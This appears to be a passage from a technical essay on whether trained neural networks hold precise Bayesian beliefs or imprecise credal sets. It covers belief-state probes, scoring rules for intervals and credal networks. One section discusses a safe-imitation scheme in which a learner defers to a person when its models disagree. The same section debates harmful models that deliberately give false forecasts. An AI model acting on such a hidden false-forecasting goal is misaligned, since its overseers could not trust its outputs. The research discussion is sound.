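$$q^*(x\mid h)=P(x\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,P(x\mid\theta,h).$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the single forecast obtained by averaging all hypotheses with their updated weights.

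For example, suppose each training sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7. The best forecast for the first toss is a 0.5 probability of heads. If that toss is heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the sequence comes from the 0.7 coin to 0.7, and the forecast for the next toss becomes $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$.

| Tosses so far | Weight of the 0.7 coin | Forecast of heads |
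|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gradient descent can find these numbers without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a network still forecasts 0.5 after one head, but the second toss is heads in 58% of the training sequences that start with heads. If a single weight sets this forecast, as in the toy network described earlier, the average slope of the loss is the forecast minus the observed frequency, or −0.08. Each step therefore raises the forecast until it reaches 0.58.

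A forecaster that assigned no probabilities to the two coins would do worse. If it kept the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first head, it would forecast 0.5 again under the maximin rule. Its average loss on the second toss would be 0.693, compared with 0.680 for a forecast of 0.58.

The training data supply the prior. The designer may have no idea how likely each coin is, but each coin appears with some frequency in training, and the network can learn that frequency. This also applies to the unpredictable odd bits in Kosoy's string. If a network trained on many such strings and half of the odd bits were 1, it would minimise its loss by forecasting 0.5 for each odd bit it couldn't predict, whether or not it had good grounds for that number.

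Averaging over hypotheses also adds little log loss. On any sequence, the Bayesian forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the task from the start by at most $-\ln P(\theta)$. With two equally likely coins, the excess is at most 0.69, however many tosses there are.

### Networks trained on known mixtures

Ortega and colleagues tested the theory on a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each input to the next. They trained it on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. The best forecaster for this task follows Laplace's rule, so it needs only the counts of heads and tails. The researchers plotted the network's memory states and found a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

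In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on ten forecasting tasks and four two-armed bandit problems, all with known Bayesian solutions. They trained ten networks on each task in 20-step episodes and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian solutions. In the examples shown, they still did when episodes lasted 30 steps.

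The result isn't limited to log loss, because the networks in the bandit problems learned to maximise average reward. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents trained this way act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities, though a different form of meta-training can change that.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian solutions. They could translate a network's state into the corresponding Bayesian state and get nearly the same output. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks kept information that a Bayesian discards. For example, a Bayesian is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network might not be, because training doesn't force it to merge the two.

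Finding a belief in a network's internal states with a flexible probe doesn't prove that training put it there. In the bandit problems, the researchers could often recover the Bayesian state about as accurately from an untrained network with random weights. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, from which the probe, itself a network, can calculate the right belief.

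### Belief states in transformers

Researchers later looked for Bayesian beliefs in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They used sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit symbols as they go. An observer's belief state is its distribution over the hidden states.

A belief state can contain more than a forecast of the next symbol. Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. After seeing "10", the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the observer assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. But the probability that the bit after next is 1 is zero in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

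Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on two processes of this kind. The first has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. They fitted a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, and recovered the fractal from a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations. The probe still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to belief states shuffled among the inputs, it mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it cannot be explained by the network's structure before training.

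The second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many with the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-bit forecasts much less well ($R^2=0.31$). So the network had learned distinctions that weren't needed to forecast the next bit, although the researchers had to combine the activations from every layer to find them.

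A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), argues that the transformer's attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier inputs, alters the ideal Bayesian updates. A network can therefore approximate the right belief without following Bayes' rule at each step.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six open language models that had not been trained specifically on such processes. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language model had to work out from each sequence which process was generating it and which state that process was in. Its forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that,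 linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

The researchers also edited the activations the probes had identified. Their main edits left the model's forecasts roughly as accurate as before, while control edits that substituted an unrelated belief made the forecasts much worse. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it indicates that the model uses the encoded belief. The earlier test for a credal set also requires edits of this kind.

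Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, Balcells and colleagues could read a better forecast from the activations than the model gave. A model's output can therefore be a poor guide to what the model represents internally.

Researchers have found less when they searched language models without choosing the process first. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of activations arranged like belief states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researchers edited the activations.

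All of these studies looked for a single distribution over hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also follows the usual design, in which researchers specify a process, calculate the belief states exactly and check whether the network represents them. The hidden states then have definite probabilities, so the network does not need a credal set. The studies show that networks can represent precise beliefs where they are appropriate. Balcells and colleagues also fitted their main probes after at least 15,000 letters, when the model had presumably settled on a process. If language models have imprecise beliefs about unfamiliar processes, they seem more likely to appear near the start.

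### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models often improve at a task when their input contains examples of it, even though their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have suggested that it is approximately Bayesian. One test uses the martingale property, under which a forecast shouldn't change on average when the forecaster imagines more data.

The two coins illustrate the property. After one head, the forecast probability of heads on the second toss is 0.58. A Bayesian can forecast the third toss by imagining each outcome of the second. Heads has probability 0.58 and would raise the forecast to 0.638. Tails has probability 0.42 and would return it to 0.5. The average is $0.58\times0.638+0.42\times0.5=0.58$, the same as before. Imagining a toss provides no new evidence, so it shouldn't change the forecast on average.

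In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave language models some data, had them generate more and checked whether their forecasts drifted. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, though not every model on every task. For comparison, they ran the same checks on a Bayesian model.

| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
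|---|---|---|---|
| coin tosses | 50 | 25 | most models within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 outside it for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| coin tosses | 50 | 100 | more frequent departures |
| numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more coin tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

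That conclusion is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian, but small errors can add up over a long sequence. If a model had a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, it would have a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short for this reason. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also accepts that these failures rule out exact Bayesian forecasting. For instance, reordering the examples can change a model's forecast when the order should be irrelevant. But it argues that a model's total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's. The models Falck and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

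Neither result would indicate a credal set. If a forecaster passes every test of this kind, the order of the data never affects its forecasts, and by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti they are exactly those of a Bayesian with one prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the debate as partly about whether a forecaster trained without explicit hypotheses can be interpreted as Bayesian in this way.

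A model that fails the martingale test still defines exactly one distribution over sequences, because multiplying its successive forecasts gives each possible sequence a single probability. Failing the test shows only that, in this distribution, later observations differ systematically from earlier ones. A Bayesian with precise beliefs would also fail the test if they believed that a coin became more likely to land heads as it wore down.

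### When the premises fail

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) lists the ideal conditions as enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training never fully meets these conditions, and the usual result is a precise forecast that differs from the ideal one.

A network with too little capacity may be unable to store the evidence it needs. If a network in the two-coin task could not remember any tosses, its best forecast would be 0.5 every time, the same as for a Bayesian with no memory. Mikulik and colleagues tested networks that saw only the last few steps, and short windows made them perform much worse. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest language model that Balcells and colleagues tested, sometimes did no better than a predictor using only the last letter.

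An infra-Bayesian learner in this situation could use a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. An ordinary network has to give a complete forecast every time, and log loss favours whichever available forecast is closest on average to the training distribution.

Imperfect optimisation can leave a network with a different prior from the one in its training data. If the training data contain only a limited number of coins, the best forecaster memorises their biases, but a network may instead learn a general solution that treats any bias as possible. With the two coins above, a memorising forecaster never gives heads a probability above 0.7, while Laplace's rule gives 0.92 after ten heads in a row. Earlier researchers found that transformers move from memorising to the general solution as the number of training tasks grows, even though memorising would still give a lower loss. With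 an intermediate number of tasks, a network may learn the general solution first and then switch to memorising. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both effects. Each solution has a single prior, so the network's belief would be precise either way.

The premise about inputs is the one least likely to hold for systems in wide use. The derivation doesn't constrain forecasts after histories that never occur in training, and it constrains them very little after rare ones. A run of 50 heads would appear in about one in 110 million sequences from the two coins. The Bayesian forecast of heads after such a run is 0.7, but a network that forecast 0.99 would have almost the same average training loss. If someone then gave the network a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, such runs would be fairly common. Its forecasts after them would depend on how it generalises, which the theory doesn't predict.

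That allows for imprecise beliefs but doesn't make them likely. A network might treat unfamiliar inputs cautiously, or it might be confidently wrong. Researchers would still need something like the ticket test to show that its beliefs were imprecise.

### One set of weights and many hypotheses

Gradient descent normally returns one setting of a network's weights. The usual Bayesian treatment of neural networks instead puts a probability distribution over the possible settings. For example, *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) presents a way to learn a prior over weights from a collection of datasets. The number of weight settings doesn't determine how many hypotheses a network can represent, so an ordinary network may represent more than one.

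The issue came up in a debate about Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's method for safe imitation. Their learner keeps many models of the person it imitates and updates the weight on each by Bayes' rule. It acts only when the leading models agree, and otherwise asks the person. If the true model is among the leading ones, a harmful model can't cause the learner to act unless the true model agrees with it.

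Critics objected that deep learning doesn't produce such a collection. In their view, gradient descent is more like a search for the single most probable model, and an efficient learner would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Defenders suggested training an ensemble of networks from different random starting points. The critics expected those networks to be too similar to provide independent checks.

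Another proposal was to meta-train one network on many artificial environments and let it abstain from forecasting when it was uncertain. Proponents argued that a model that deliberately gives a false forecast must already represent at least two possibilities, the truth and the falsehood. They concluded that a learning algorithm powerful enough to find that model should also be able to find one that uses the same information to abstain. Critics replied that the abstaining model might be much harder for gradient descent to find, and that good training results wouldn't guarantee that caution was the network's actual goal.

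The two-coin task shows why the critics' point about weights doesn't settle what happens in the activations. After one head, a network that used only the most probable hypothesis would forecast heads with probability 0.7. Its average loss on the next toss would be 0.713, which is worse than if it ignored the evidence and forecast 0.5. Prediction training therefore favours a network that takes both coins into account. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained behaved like Bayesian predictors that average over hypotheses, even though each had only one set of weights.

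But Cohen and Hutter's method needs more than that average. A forecast of 0.58 could come from weighing the two coins or from certainty that the coin has a bias of 0.58. Aswadi and colleagues distinguish these cases by having the network generate many long continuations. In the two-coin task, the frequency of heads should settle near 0.7 in about 70% of the continuations and near 0.3 in about 30%. They tested this on a transformer trained on coins of every bias. After the transformer saw 5 ones and 27 zeros, the spread of its continuations closely matched the correct Bayesian distribution over biases.

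This recovers several hypotheses together with their weights. The result must be a second-order distribution rather than a credal set, because the continuations all come from the one distribution that the network's forecasts define. An agent could still treat those hypotheses as a set. Cohen and Hutter's learner, for example, uses the weights to choose the leading models but then requires them all to agree. That rule makes the learner cautious, even though its prior is precise.

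A network could also contain a credal set that doesn't show in its forecasts. The prediction-market algorithm described earlier makes precise forecasts from imprecise hypotheses, and Wei notes in *Bayes-filtered transformers* that even a network with perfect Bayesian forecasts never explicitly represents a posterior. In the two-coin task, however, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't determine the forecast of 0.58, so the network would also need the weights of the two coins. Once it had those weights, keeping a separate set wouldn't reduce log loss. Training doesn't always remove information that forecasts don't need, though, as the surplus information in Mikulik and colleagues' networks shows.

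Text written by people may be an exception. A language model that predicts what someone with an imprecise belief will say or choose could benefit from representing that person's credal set. For instance, it might forecast with 80% confidence that a bettor will choose red over black in Ellsberg's urn. The set would be part of its model of the bettor, but its own belief about the bettor would still be precise.

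## Can a network be trained to report a set of distributions?

A network that outputs one probability cannot report a credal set, but a designer could easily give it two outputs, a lower and an upper probability. The designer would then need a loss that is lowest when both are right. Proper scoring rules such as log loss meet this requirement for a single probability, but no equivalent rule exists for intervals.

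### Scoring an interval with one number

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for intervals is strictly proper. A rule is strictly proper if it is always better for forecasters to report what they believe than to report anything else. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result in *Scoring imprecise credences* and show which assumptions it needs.

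Suppose a forecaster reports an interval of probabilities for an event and then receives a penalty. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler assume that the penalty is a number that depends only on the report and on whether the event happens, and that similar intervals get similar penalties. They also assume that if a report is acceptable to the forecaster, so is any other report whose penalty is no higher, whether or not the event happens. No strictly proper penalty rule satisfies all of these assumptions.

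The proof has two steps. First, no two intervals can have the same penalty when the event happens. If two did, one would have a penalty no higher than the other's when the event doesn't happen, so it would be at least as good in both cases. A forecaster who believed the other interval would then have two acceptable reports.

Second, a penalty that changes continuously can't be different for every interval. Suppose that when the event happens, the penalty is 1 for the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.6 for the interval from 0.4 to 0.8. We can move gradually from the first interval to the second by raising either the upper end first or the lower end first. The penalty must equal 0.8 somewhere on each route, so two different intervals have the same penalty, which the first step ruled out. Precise forecasts avoid this problem because they lie on a line, with only one route between any two of them.

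Ordinary training meets the conditions on the penalty almost automatically, because the loss is a number that depends on the output and the observed label, and gradient descent needs it to change smoothly. Adding a few discontinuities to the penalty wouldn't help, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that it would need them in every region of possible intervals, however small. Infinite penalties don't help either.

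They would instead weaken strict propriety, so that the forecaster's own belief only has to be among the best reports. But under a few more assumptions, such as that an interval gets a lower penalty if all of it is closer to the truth, any such score treats each interval as a single probability somewhere inside it. If a score uses the midpoint, for example, the interval from 0 to 1 always gets the same penalty as a forecast of exactly 0.5.

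An interval's penalty lies between the penalties of its two ends, so some probability $p$ in the interval has the same penalty as the interval when the event happens, and some probability $q$ has the same penalty when it doesn't. If $p$ and $q$ differed, the interval would have either a lower penalty than every probability between them, whether or not the event happened, or a higher penalty than all of them in both cases. The assumptions require every belief to be rational for someone who holds it, and no rational belief to be worse than another in all cases. This rules out both possibilities, so $p$ and $q$ must be equal.

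In philosophy, Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that people who care only about accuracy must reject any requirement to have imprecise beliefs. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out that the standard accuracy-based approaches make it rational to switch between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence, and propose an approach that forbids arbitrary switches from precise to imprecise. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that only some accuracy measures recommend imprecision, and only when paired with certain decision rules.

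A network can have the same problem. If the loss depends only on the interval's midpoint, widening the interval equally on both sides doesn't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't favor a wider or narrower interval. The final width may then depend on the network's starting weights and would not reflect its evidence.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a related result without assuming continuity. It calls a score proper if an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster's set runs from 0 to 1, it includes both certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report whether or not the event happens. But a forecaster who believes exactly 0.6 must expect to do at least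 as well by reporting 0.6 as by reporting "0 to 1", so the two reports must always get the same score. The same argument applies to any belief short of certainty, so a proper score has to be constant.

### Scores tied to a decision

Singh and colleagues trace the problem to indecision. The possible reports may rank differently under different distributions in the forecaster's set, so no score can motivate the forecaster without a decision rule. They suggest that the person who will use the forecast should announce a decision rule and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting profit.

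For example, suppose the user wants to buy a ticket worth 1 if event E happens, and must name a price limit before a random draw sets the price. Under the maximin rule, the best limit is the lower probability of E. A forecaster whose probability interval for E is 0.2 to 0.6, and who judges its own pay by the same rule, cannot gain by lying, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because reporting 0.2 to 0.9, or exactly 0.2, leads to the same limit and therefore the same pay.

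In 2024 Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson studied scores for users who follow the maximin rule, and Singh and colleagues describe their score as proper in the same weak sense. The minimax theorem suggests why there is little reason to report a set when the decision problem is known, since the least favourable distribution in the set could replace it. The rest of the set is useful only if the user may face other decisions.

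Changing the announced rule doesn't solve the problem. Singh and colleagues show that no score of this type is strictly proper if the user's rule respects every ranking shared by all the distributions in the set. The result applies to Jason Konek's proposal to weigh the best case against the worst.

Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster reports. Suppose the forecaster believes the interval from $a$ to $b$ but reports the interval from $a'$ to $b'$. The user draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and acts on the probability

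$$q_\lambda=(1-\lambda)a'+\lambda b'.$$

The forecaster doesn't know $\lambda$ in advance, but it evaluates each possible draw using the matching point in its own interval, $p_\lambda=(1-\lambda)a+\lambda b$. If the penalty is the squared difference between $q_\lambda$ and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), and every $\lambda$ is equally likely, a dishonest report costs an extra

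$$\int_0^1(q_\lambda-p_\lambda)^2\,d\lambda.$$

This is zero only if both ends of the reported interval are right. A forecaster who believes 0.2 to 0.6 but reports exactly 0.4 expects a loss about 0.013 higher than one who reports honestly.

This method gets an honest report from a forecaster that already has a credal set, but it wouldn't teach a network to form one. In training, the outcomes come from data, in which the event has some frequency $p$. That frequency is the same for every $\lambda$, so the extra penalty becomes

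$$\int_0^1(q_\lambda-p)^2\,d\lambda,$$

which is lowest when $a'=b'=p$. Gradient descent on this score would therefore push a network with two outputs towards a precise forecast. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

The result changes if the data come in groups. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier method for learning from several datasets, which trains a portfolio of forecasters and lets the user choose how cautious to be. Suppose an event has a frequency of 0.2 in one dataset and 0.6 in another. A designer could give a network $\lambda$ as an input and train it on a loss that weights the second dataset by $\lambda$ and the first by $1-\lambda$. The network's best forecast would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1. But if the designer pooled equal amounts of the two datasets and left out $\lambda$, the network would learn to forecast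 0.4. The imprecision comes from the designer's decision not to give the datasets fixed weights.

### Training a second-order distribution

Evidential networks output a second-order distribution instead of a set, and the width of that distribution could also represent ignorance. There are two obvious ways to apply log loss to this output. One scores the distribution's mean, and the other scores every probability in the distribution and averages the scores. The table shows both for a coin that lands heads half the time.

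| Network's distribution over the chance of heads | Log loss of the average forecast | Average of the log losses |
|---|---|---|
| certain that it is 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.780 |
| anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 1.000 |

The first loss does not distinguish between the three. The second favours complete certainty about the chance, even if the network has little evidence about this coin. A designer can add a penalty for certainty to the loss, but the width of the distribution then depends partly on the size of that penalty.

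Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman have shown that the problem is general. No loss on observed outcomes rewards a faithful second-order distribution in the way that proper scoring rules reward a faithful probability. The reason is simple for a coin. Suppose a forecaster's second-order distribution has an average of $m$. If a report $Q$ has a loss of $L(Q,1)$ on heads and $L(Q,0)$ on tails, the forecaster expects a loss of

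$$mL(Q,1)+(1-m)L(Q,0).$$

Only the average $m$ appears in this formula, so two forecasters with the same average have the same best reports, even if their second-order distributions differ.

Pairs of outcomes reveal more. Daniel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network should learn to predict two independent outcomes for the same input. In the two-coin task, the chance of heads on any one toss is 0.5, but the chance that one coin lands heads twice is

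$$\tfrac12(0.3^2+0.7^2)=0.29.$$

For a coin known to be fair, the probability of two heads is 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the coin's bias, given the network's information. The same uncertainty affects the network's forecast of the second outcome when it receives the first as input. If its information establishes that the coin is fair, the forecast stays at 0.5. If its information doesn't settle which of the two coins it is, a first head raises the forecast to 0.58.

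A pair is two independent outcomes for the same input, such as two people's answers to the same question. Many datasets have only one outcome per input. A network trained on sequences of coin tosses gets pairs without any special design, because the tosses in each sequence come from the same coin.

The network still learns about a mixture with definite weights rather than a credal set, because the frequencies of the pairs depend on how often each coin appears in training. The pairs also don't determine the range of biases in that mixture. Suppose that 84% of coins are fair, 8% always land heads and 8% always land tails. The chance of heads is again 0.5 and the chance of two heads is again 0.29, but the possible biases now range from 0 to 1 instead of 0.3 to 0.7. Three or more tosses of each coin would narrow down the mixture further, but the result would still be a second-order distribution.

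### How working systems get their sets

Researchers have still built networks that output sets. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) notes that lower probabilities in machine learning usually come from a collection of forecasters or from predictive intervals. In the methods below, the designer's choices or the randomness of training largely determine the set.

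In credal Bayesian deep learning, the designer supplies the set of distributions. *Imprecise Bayesian Neural Networks* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and a model of how the data depend on those weights. The designer of a credal version specifies several plausible priors and several plausible models. For example, the priors might be bell curves centred on zero with variances of 3, 5 and 7, and the models might be different network architectures.

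The method then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of prior and architecture. Three priors and four architectures give 12 updated distributions over weights, each of which produces its own forecast. The credal set consists of those forecasts and all their mixtures. To give a set of likely outcomes, the designer can find the smallest region that each forecast gives a probability of, say, 95%, and take the union of these regions. Every distribution in the credal set then gives the union a probability of at least 95%.

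Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for large networks. A common substitute is variational inference, which uses gradient descent to bring a simpler distribution as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior. In a credal network, this would happen separately for each combination of prior and architecture. Training would not reward the set as a whole for being the right size.

Caprio and colleagues report that their networks performed better than an ensemble of ordinary Bayesian networks at modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas and predicting motion for self-driving cars. The drawback is that their method needs a separate update for each pairing of a prior with a model.

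They also argue that credal networks are more robust when the world differs from the designer's assumptions, because the closest member of a set is at least as close to the truth as any one member chosen in advance. That is true, but it is weak evidence for the method, which also has to keep the set small enough to use. The set of all distributions always contains the truth but supports hardly any useful forecasts.

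The motivation also differs from infra-Bayesianism's. Caprio and colleagues assume that one precise model is ideal but that nobody knows exactly which, so their set represents the designer's uncertainty about that model.

Interval networks compute with ranges. In some designs, each weight is a range, and the network calculates the lowest and highest outputs that weights within those ranges could produce. In the one-weight network described earlier, a weight anywhere from −0.85 to 0.85 gives a forecast from 0.3 to 0.7. Gradient descent adjusts the ends of each range, so the loss has to determine how wide the output range should be.

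Suppose the loss applies log loss to both ends of the output interval. Once the outcome is known, one end will have been the better forecast. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that the loss gives to the worse end, with the rest going to the better end. For an event with frequency $p$ and $\alpha$ below 1/2, the expected loss is lowest when the two ends are

$$a=\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+(1-\alpha)(1-p)},\qquad b=\frac{(1-\alpha)p}{(1-\alpha)p+\alpha(1-p)}.$$

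If $\alpha$ is 1/4 and $p$ is 0.5, the network learns to report 0.25 to 0.75. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 or more, the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5. The network reports the same interval for a known fair coin as for the first toss in the two-coin task, because heads comes up half the time in both. With this loss, the interval's width reflects the designer's choice of $\alpha$, not uncertainty about the coin's bias. A designer could instead train one end of the interval on the hardest examples in each batch, which is a form of distributionally robust optimisation.

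A simpler method is to use an ensemble. A designer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and takes the lowest and highest forecasts as the ends of an interval. Gradient descent minimises each network's log loss as usual. The interval exists because the runs differ by chance and the designer keeps their forecasts separate. Ensemble forecasts are usually averaged, which gives a precise forecast.

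The networks will tend to agree where the training data determine the answer. In the two-coin task, well-trained networks all forecast about 0.58 after one head, so the ensemble's interval is nearly a point even though one head doesn't settle which coin is being flipped. After 50 heads in a row, which almost never happens in training, their forecasts could be far apart. An ensemble can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs, although the networks might also all make the same mistake.

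The interval's width also depends on the number of networks. If their forecasts were drawn uniformly at random between 0.3 and 0.7, five networks would give an interval about 0.27 wide on average, and 20 would give one about 0.36 wide. Training and running 20 networks takes about 20 times as much compute as training and running one.

A system has to measure a set before it can use the set's size, however the set was produced. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues take the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty, the lowest as the part due to chance, and the difference as ignorance. With an ensemble, the set includes every forecast between those of the networks, so comparing only the networks' own forecasts can give the wrong answer. If two networks forecast 0.3 and 0.7, both forecasts have entropy 0.61, and the difference is zero. But the set also contains 0.5, whose entropy is 0.69, so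 the correct difference is 0.08.

Chau and colleagues propose a family of measures that compares upper and lower probabilities directly. The simplest takes the largest gap between the two for any event. Every possible group of labels counts as an event, so ten labels give 1,024 events to check, and each extra label doubles the number. Chau and colleagues therefore provide an upper bound that is much faster to compute.

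The new uncertainty measures were tested on selective classification, in which a system declines to classify the inputs it is least sure about. A good measure makes the system more accurate on the inputs that remain. The new measures performed well against established ones and remained practical with many labels, unlike some of the older ones. This is evidence that the width of a set can identify doubtful inputs. It doesn't show that the network has the right set, because selective classification depends only on how the measure ranks the inputs, and that ranking would be the same if every interval were twice as wide.

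### Sets that never narrow

A credal set is useful to a learner only if evidence can change it. Bayes' rule never narrows a set that includes every possible prior, which is the obvious way to represent complete ignorance. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

In the two-coin task, let $w$ be the prior weight of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. But a weight of 0 or 1 never changes, so a set that contains every $w$ from 0 to 1 still contains every weight in that range after any number of tosses. The table shows the forecasts for the next toss.

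| Heads minus tails so far | Forecasts from all priors | Forecasts from priors between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.304 to 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.309 to 0.698 |
| 5 | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.465 to 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.692 to 0.700 |

Removing only the two extreme priors doesn't help. After ten heads in a row, someone who gave the 0.7 coin a prior weight of one in ten million still gives it a weight of only about 0.0005. Enough tosses would eventually outweigh any remaining prior, but after any given number of tosses, some priors are still too extreme to have been outweighed. The designer therefore has to exclude a whole range of priors near the extremes, as in the last column of the table, and the limit of 0.01 is arbitrary, which is a practical case of Carr's complaint about sharp boundaries.

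Another remedy is to discard hypotheses that predict badly. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* keeps only the models whose likelihood on the data is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. Suppose that fraction is 0.1 and the hypotheses are all the possible biases of a coin. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the set runs from about 0.37 to 0.93, and after 70 heads in 100, it runs from about 0.60 to 0.79. The set narrows even though it starts with every possible bias. However, the fraction is another arbitrary threshold, and because the method ignores payoffs, it can make an agent abandon its earlier plans, as full Bayesian updating does.

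In some problems, an agent can learn even if its set never narrows. Suppose an agent forecasts a long sequence of tosses from one of the two coins. Before the first toss, it chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case total log loss. The least favourable distribution gives the coins equal weight, so the best policy is to forecast as a Bayesian with that prior would. The agent forecasts 0.58 after one head and approaches 0.7 as the lead of heads over tails grows. The infra-Bayesian update preserves this policy, whereas an agent that updates each distribution separately and applies the maximin rule afresh to every toss always forecasts 0.5.

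This works because the two coins are equally hard to predict. If the choice were between the 0.3 coin and a fair one, the fair coin would be the worst case, and the best forecast for it is always 0.5. The maximin policy would therefore forecast 0.5 every time and never learn to recognise the 0.3 coin. An infra-Bayesian agent could avoid this by making each coin a separate hypothesis in its prior.

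### When repeated updates settle

A set may also fail to settle as evidence accumulates. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) ask when an update rule has a fixed point, a credal set that the rule leaves unchanged. They measure the distance between two sets by the farthest that any member of either set is from the nearest member of the other. For two intervals, this is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends.

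Their first theorem states that a fixed point exists if the space of possible outcomes is compact (for numbers, bounded and including its boundary) and similar sets always have similar updates. The theorem fails without the second condition. Suppose a rule moves an interval up by 0.1 if its upper end is below 0.9 and otherwise moves it down by 0.1, cutting off anything below zero. Every update moves the upper end, so no interval is a fixed point.

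The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that an agent will reach one or that it will reflect the evidence. If heads comes up every time in the two-coin task, the interval of weights from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and it is also the clearest case of belief inertia. Certainty about either coin is a fixed point too.

For a unique fixed point that every starting set approaches, Caprio and colleagues require each update to bring any two sets closer together, by an amount that depends on how far apart they are. They claim that credal Bayesian deep learning meets this requirement if the evidence stays the same, no prior rules anything out and the likelihood of the evidence stays between two positive limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With a single likelihood model, they say that each update multiplies the distance by at most

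$$\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac14\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big).$$

That claim cannot be right as stated. If the evidence is equally likely under every hypothesis, then $\alpha=\beta$ and the formula gives zero, so one update should make all credal sets identical. But Bayes' rule leaves every prior unchanged when the evidence is uninformative. The two coins are another counterexample. The formula gives about 0.21 for a toss that lands heads, so distances should shrink by more than three quarters, but prior weights of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.023 and 0.045, which are further apart.

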